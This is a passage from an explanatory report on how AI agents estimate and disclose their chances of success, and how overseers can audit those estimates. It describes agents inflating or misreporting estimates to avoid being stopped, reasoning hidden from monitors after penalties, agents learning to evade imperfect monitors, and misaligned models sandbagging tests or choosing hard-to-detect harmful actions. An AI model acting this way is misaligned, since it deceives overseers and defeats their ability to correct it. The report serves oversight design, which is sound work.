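The agent's reasoning may also become an unreliable guide to its true estimate. In toy experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

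### Rewards that make doubt safe to report

An overseer can reduce the incentive to misreport by making sure agents don't lose reward for reporting doubt. In the earlier example, a stopped run earned zero, so agents with chances between 25% and 50% gained by reporting 50%. If a stopped run earns 0.25 instead, an agent with a 30% chance earns 0.25 by being honest and 0.05 by reporting 50%. An agent with a 60% chance earns 0.36 by reporting honestly and continuing, so it has no reason to give up. Under this reward rule, the right amount for a stopped run is τ² for any threshold τ.

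This corrects the agent's decision to stop, but not its estimate. The agent gets the same 0.25 for every report below 50%, so it has no reason to distinguish a 10% chance from a 40% chance. The reward could also teach an agent to give up immediately on hard tasks that it might otherwise have learned to do. If the overseer offers extra time or help instead of this reward, agents that don't need it may report low estimates to get it.

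If the overseer needs only a decision, it can ask for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision maker can reward a single expert for recommending the action the decision maker would prefer, without making random choices. The agent could receive a small, fixed share of the overseer's gain or loss if it recommends continuing, and nothing if it recommends stopping. It would then recommend continuing only when the overseer gains more from continuing than from stopping. If the agent also benefits from continuing for other reasons, the overseer has to offset that benefit.

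Another approach is to score the agent on something the overseer can observe whether or not the run continues. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes this for decision markets. For example, a coding agent might predict whether its current patch will pass hidden tests that the overseer runs immediately, so the overseer could score the prediction even if it then stopped the run. However, the prediction is useful only if passing those tests is a good sign of eventual success, and an unfinished patch may fail them even when the run is going well.

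*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random decisions, compensation, proxies, and scores that set forecasters against each other as interchangeable ways of fixing the incentives. For agents, these methods have very different drawbacks. Random decisions use computing time on runs that will probably fail, compensation requires some knowledge of the agent's preferences, and a proxy requires a good early test.

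### Independent estimates and random audits

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by having an external monitor decide whether to stop the run, using the agent's estimate only as extra information. The monitor should gain nothing from the run continuing. A large gap between the monitor's estimate and the agent's is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove misreporting, since the agent may be overconfident or have information that the monitor lacks.

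The monitor can become less reliable if training rewards the agent for satisfying it. Baum argues that when an imperfect monitor penalizes violations, more training can make an agent better at evading it. A better monitor can help, but the agent still has an incentive to evade it. An overseer should keep at least one check out of the training reward and use it only to measure whether the agent's reports are still accurate.

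The overseer can audit agents' estimates by letting a random share of flagged runs finish. This reveals false stops and shows whether agents are understating their chances. If agents report a 30% chance of success on each of 100 sampled runs and 55 succeed, the reports were much too low. The overseer should also audit confident runs by checking their results against evidence that the agent didn't produce. Otherwise, an agent that inflates its estimates to avoid review may never be caught.

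An audit of outcomes can show that the reports are biased, but not that the consequences caused the bias. To test whether they did, the overseer can randomly assign similar tasks to two groups. In one, it tells the agent that it will stop runs with low estimates. In the other, it tells the agent that it will only record the estimates, and keeps that promise. If the average estimate is 75% in the first group and 60% in the second, the threat of stopping has probably raised the reports by about 15 points, provided that the agent isn't also working differently. The comparison should use the first estimate in each run, because later estimates in the first group come only from runs that the overseer hasn't stopped.

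## Whether agents should disclose their estimates, and to whom

An agent could use its success estimate only for its own decisions, log it for auditors and for the operators who deploy and run the agent, or show it to the user who asked for the work. A developer can combine these options, but they require different levels of accuracy and create different incentives.

### Private, logged or shown

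An agent can act on a private estimate immediately, without anyone having to read a message. For example, a coding agent that gives its fix a 40% chance of passing the hidden tests can write another test before submitting. The agent also has less reason to inflate an estimate that nobody else uses to decide whether to stop or review its work.

But nobody can correct an estimate they never see, and an agent that acts on inflated estimates will take on work it can't do, as the models did in the contract experiment.

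An operator who logs an agent's estimates alongside outcomes can measure the agent's bias and correct for it, set thresholds, and notice when a new model needs a different correction. Logging is useful even if the estimates turn out to be inaccurate, because the operator needs the log to find that out. After an accident, an investigator can also check whether the agent had predicted failure and continued anyway.

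A log of estimates doesn't help the current run unless someone reads it in time. It can also make a deployment look supervised when nobody is watching. And if the operator later uses the logged estimates to train agents or choose between them, the agents gain a reason to misreport.

The case for showing users the estimate is that they often know things the agent and the operator don't, such as a missing requirement or how much harm a failure would do. A 70% chance of success may be fine for a draft chart but not for a payroll change. Users also struggle to decide when to check an agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were still unsure about this even when they could take control of the agent's screen.

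However, most users see too few runs to learn an agent's bias, so they may assume that a report of 90% means a 90% chance of success. Showing the estimate to someone who can stop the run also gives the agent incentives to inflate it, as the previous section described.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) offers a little evidence on whether an audience alone changes the estimate a model reports. Models debated identical copies of themselves and bet on winning, so the true chance was 50%. The average opening bet was 64.1% when bets were private and 63.5% when the opponent could see them. Where a model's private reasoning contained a number, the bet did not match it 17.6% of the time when bets were private and 20.4% when they were public. These differences are small, but the opponent had no power to stop the model.

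### What developers' products do

Cognition added confidence scores to its coding agent, Devin, in May 2025, and acknowledged that coding agents can be overconfident. Devin gives a green, yellow or red score at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. At launch, Devin went ahead with its plan automatically if the score was green and otherwise waited for the user to approve it.

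Devin can also score a backlog of tickets (requests for changes to software) before working on any of them. In Cognition's current documentation, green means Devin can do the task alone, yellow means it has specific questions, and red means the ticket should go to a human engineer. Answering Devin's questions often turns a yellow score green. These scores mainly help people choose and clarify tasks.

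A newer rule may have replaced the one that made Devin wait. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* doesn't mention confidence and says that, by default, Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback on its plan and then proceeds. Users can change this setting or tell Devin to wait for approval.

Cognition says the scores are "highly correlated with success", but its announcement gives no figures. Users would need to know the share of green, yellow and red tasks that succeeded, the number of tasks in each group, and whether the score reflects anything besides the ticket's difficulty.

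GitHub uses a similar scale for agents that sort issues (bug reports and requests) on its site. The agent rates its confidence in each change, such as adding a label or closing an issue, as high, medium or low, and records a reason. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect automatically, and the rest wait for a person. GitHub's guide, *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, gives no accuracy figures for the three levels either. It also warns that approvals are not a security control, because an agent with permission to change issues can make a change directly instead of proposing it.

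Other developers rely more on questions and plans than on scores. Google's *Interactive Plan* (2025) describes a mode in which its coding agent Jules reads the code, asks clarifying questions and refines a plan with the user before starting. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the company's coding agent can start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous, and then seeks approval before editing anything. OpenAI's guidance on governing agents treats it as critical that people can understand what agents are doing, which is a broader aim than reporting a chance of success.

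Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

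Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To supply technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
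| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |

None of Claude's common reasons for stopping to ask a question was that it expected to fail. An agent can be unsure which of two designs the user prefers but confident that it could build either, or it can understand a request perfectly but have little chance of completing it. How often an agent asks questions is therefore a poor substitute for its estimate of success. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

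Operators may also watch for trouble without asking the agent. Cognition said in an interview published by Anthropic that much of its engineering work goes into detecting when an agent goes off track and steering it back.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested whether people could catch an AI partner's mistakes over several turns. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model picked. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, with different versions of the model's message, and asked whether they would accept the move.

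With the model's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones.

The researchers had placed those expressions of doubt themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. In another version, the expressions of doubt appeared where the model's uncertainty was high. That uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors, and people deferred to it without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such a signal can do more harm than good. In research tasks, the confidence agents stated at the halfway point was only slightly more informative, with an average AUROC of about 0.60.

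The participants judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved during a live task. It also concerned doubt about single moves, not about the success of a whole run.

People can learn to correct for biased confidence estimates if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers to a simple visual task, with its confidence in each, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. After each of 50 trials, participants found out whether the AI had been right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI that wasn't overconfident.

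Participants found the pattern much harder to learn when the signal was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern well. Users of agents could have a similar problem. On SWE-bench Pro, larger falls in Claude Opus 4.5's confidence were slightly associated with success, which few users would guess.

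Learning was much easier in this experiment than in most work with agents. The session took about nine minutes, while a user might need weeks to see 50 long runs finish, and a new model with a different bias could arrive before then. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99, so participants only had to learn where to set the cutoff. People could not get the same results from a signal with an AUROC of 0.60, however much they practiced.

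Other studies of single decisions give mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI displayed. This helped some participants but made others worse calibrated. For example, an overconfident person working with an even more confident AI would become more overconfident.

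People use their own confidence to decide whether to follow an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer, and 36% when they were most confident. Users of an agent on a long task often have no first answer to compare, so a displayed estimate could influence them more.

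Sending doubtful cases to people doesn't ensure they will catch the errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. One kind of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5 points, which was not statistically significant. When an agent hands a task to a person, its own account of the work may likewise help less if the task is failing than if it is going well.

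### A number, a label or a reason

A percentage is the most flexible form of disclosure, because users can apply their own thresholds. In the earlier cost examples, reviewing a run was worthwhile below 80% and abandoning it was worthwhile below 20%. A yellow label covering everything from 30% to 80% would hide how close a run was to the 20% threshold. But a percentage also looks precise, and users who don't know the agent's record can't tell whether runs it rates at 85% succeed about 85% of the time.

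A range could show how much evidence supports an estimate. If 14 of the 20 past runs with similar reports in the operator's records succeeded, the success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%. A range that the agent produces itself may be no better calibrated than its percentage, and is harder to check.

Coarse labels work best when each one leads to a clear action, such as proceeding, asking a question or waiting for approval. An operator can also base the labels on past results instead of the agent's raw numbers. If runs reported at 90% succeed only 60% of the time, the operator can label them yellow to correct the overconfidence before the user sees it.

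An agent's reasons for its estimate help only if they direct attention to something the user can check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. The other three would have known what to check if the agent had reported that it guessed the youth price, but not if it had reported only an 85% chance of success.

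The researchers then compared ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. People who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The study had only 12 participants, and each display came with different tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

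A final study, also with 12 participants, tested a new interface based on the list. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. None of the displays included a success estimate, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show that extra information can reassure people without improving their accuracy.

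A notice that appears only when the estimate falls below a set threshold takes up the least attention. This matters because people pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to prefer watching for problems to approving every step, so a reliable notice would suit them.

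Users may be falsely reassured when they see no notice. With a threshold of 80% applied to the research agents' halfway estimates, a notice would appear in more than half of all runs, and most of the runs without one would still fail.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a button that lets users ask the agent how confident it is and why. This avoids unwanted interruptions, but it helps only users who already suspect a problem.

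### When better self-knowledge is a risk

An agent that knows what it can do is more useful, because it can decline tasks it would fail and ask for help in time. Barkan, Black and Sourbut point out in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* that the same knowledge could make a misused or misaligned model more dangerous. Such a model could choose the harmful actions most likely to work and avoid failed attempts that would reveal its intentions. It could also hide its abilities by scoring at a chosen level on a test.

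They estimated the size of these effects using models' predictions of success on short programming tasks. Overconfidence hindered some of the harmful uses. An overconfident model aiming for a reduced test score would also fail questions it expected to get right, so it would score well below its target and look suspicious. In most comparisons, newer and more capable models were no better at using their self-knowledge, except that newer Claude models seemed somewhat better at hitting a reduced score.

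These results were calculated from the models' stated confidence, and the models never made the decisions themselves. The tasks were also harmless and took a single step, so the results provide little evidence about how well a current agent could judge its chances of evading safeguards.

The reply is that overseers need the same knowledge. They can't set a sensible threshold, choose safe tasks or recognize a suspiciously low test score without knowing what an agent can do. Withholding research on agents' estimates would leave overseers worse informed, while agents might still get better at estimating through ordinary training.

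Overseers can get some of this knowledge without giving it to the agent. An operator can log the estimates and correct them outside the model, or use an external monitor. Training the agent to make better estimates also improves its self-knowledge, so it carries more of the risk. But external correction can also help someone with bad intentions. In a simulated series of contracts, GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every contract and made no profit on average. It would have made a profit if the threshold for accepting contracts based on its estimates had been chosen from its actual results, and a person misusing a model could choose a threshold the same way.

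Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the agent learns to predict. Training a coding agent to recognize which bugs it can fix is clearly useful, but training it to predict whether a monitor will notice a particular action would mainly help it avoid being noticed. Developers can do the first without the second, although some of the skill may transfer.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Other articles require that the system keep automatic logs and that its instructions state how accurate it is.

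None of these articles requires a success estimate for each run. A provider could use one to help meet the oversight duty, but an inflated estimate might encourage the over-reliance described in Article 14. Autonomy alone doesn't make an agent subject to these duties, so they usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The proposed deadlines were December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers need to check the dates in the current text of the Act.

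Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular ways for people and agents to interact. It says that requiring people to approve every action, for example, would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Requiring agents to display a success estimate could have a similar problem, since an agent that reported 90% on every run would comply. It would be harder to comply with a useless number if the rule required recording estimates with outcomes and publishing how often tasks succeeded at each estimated probability.
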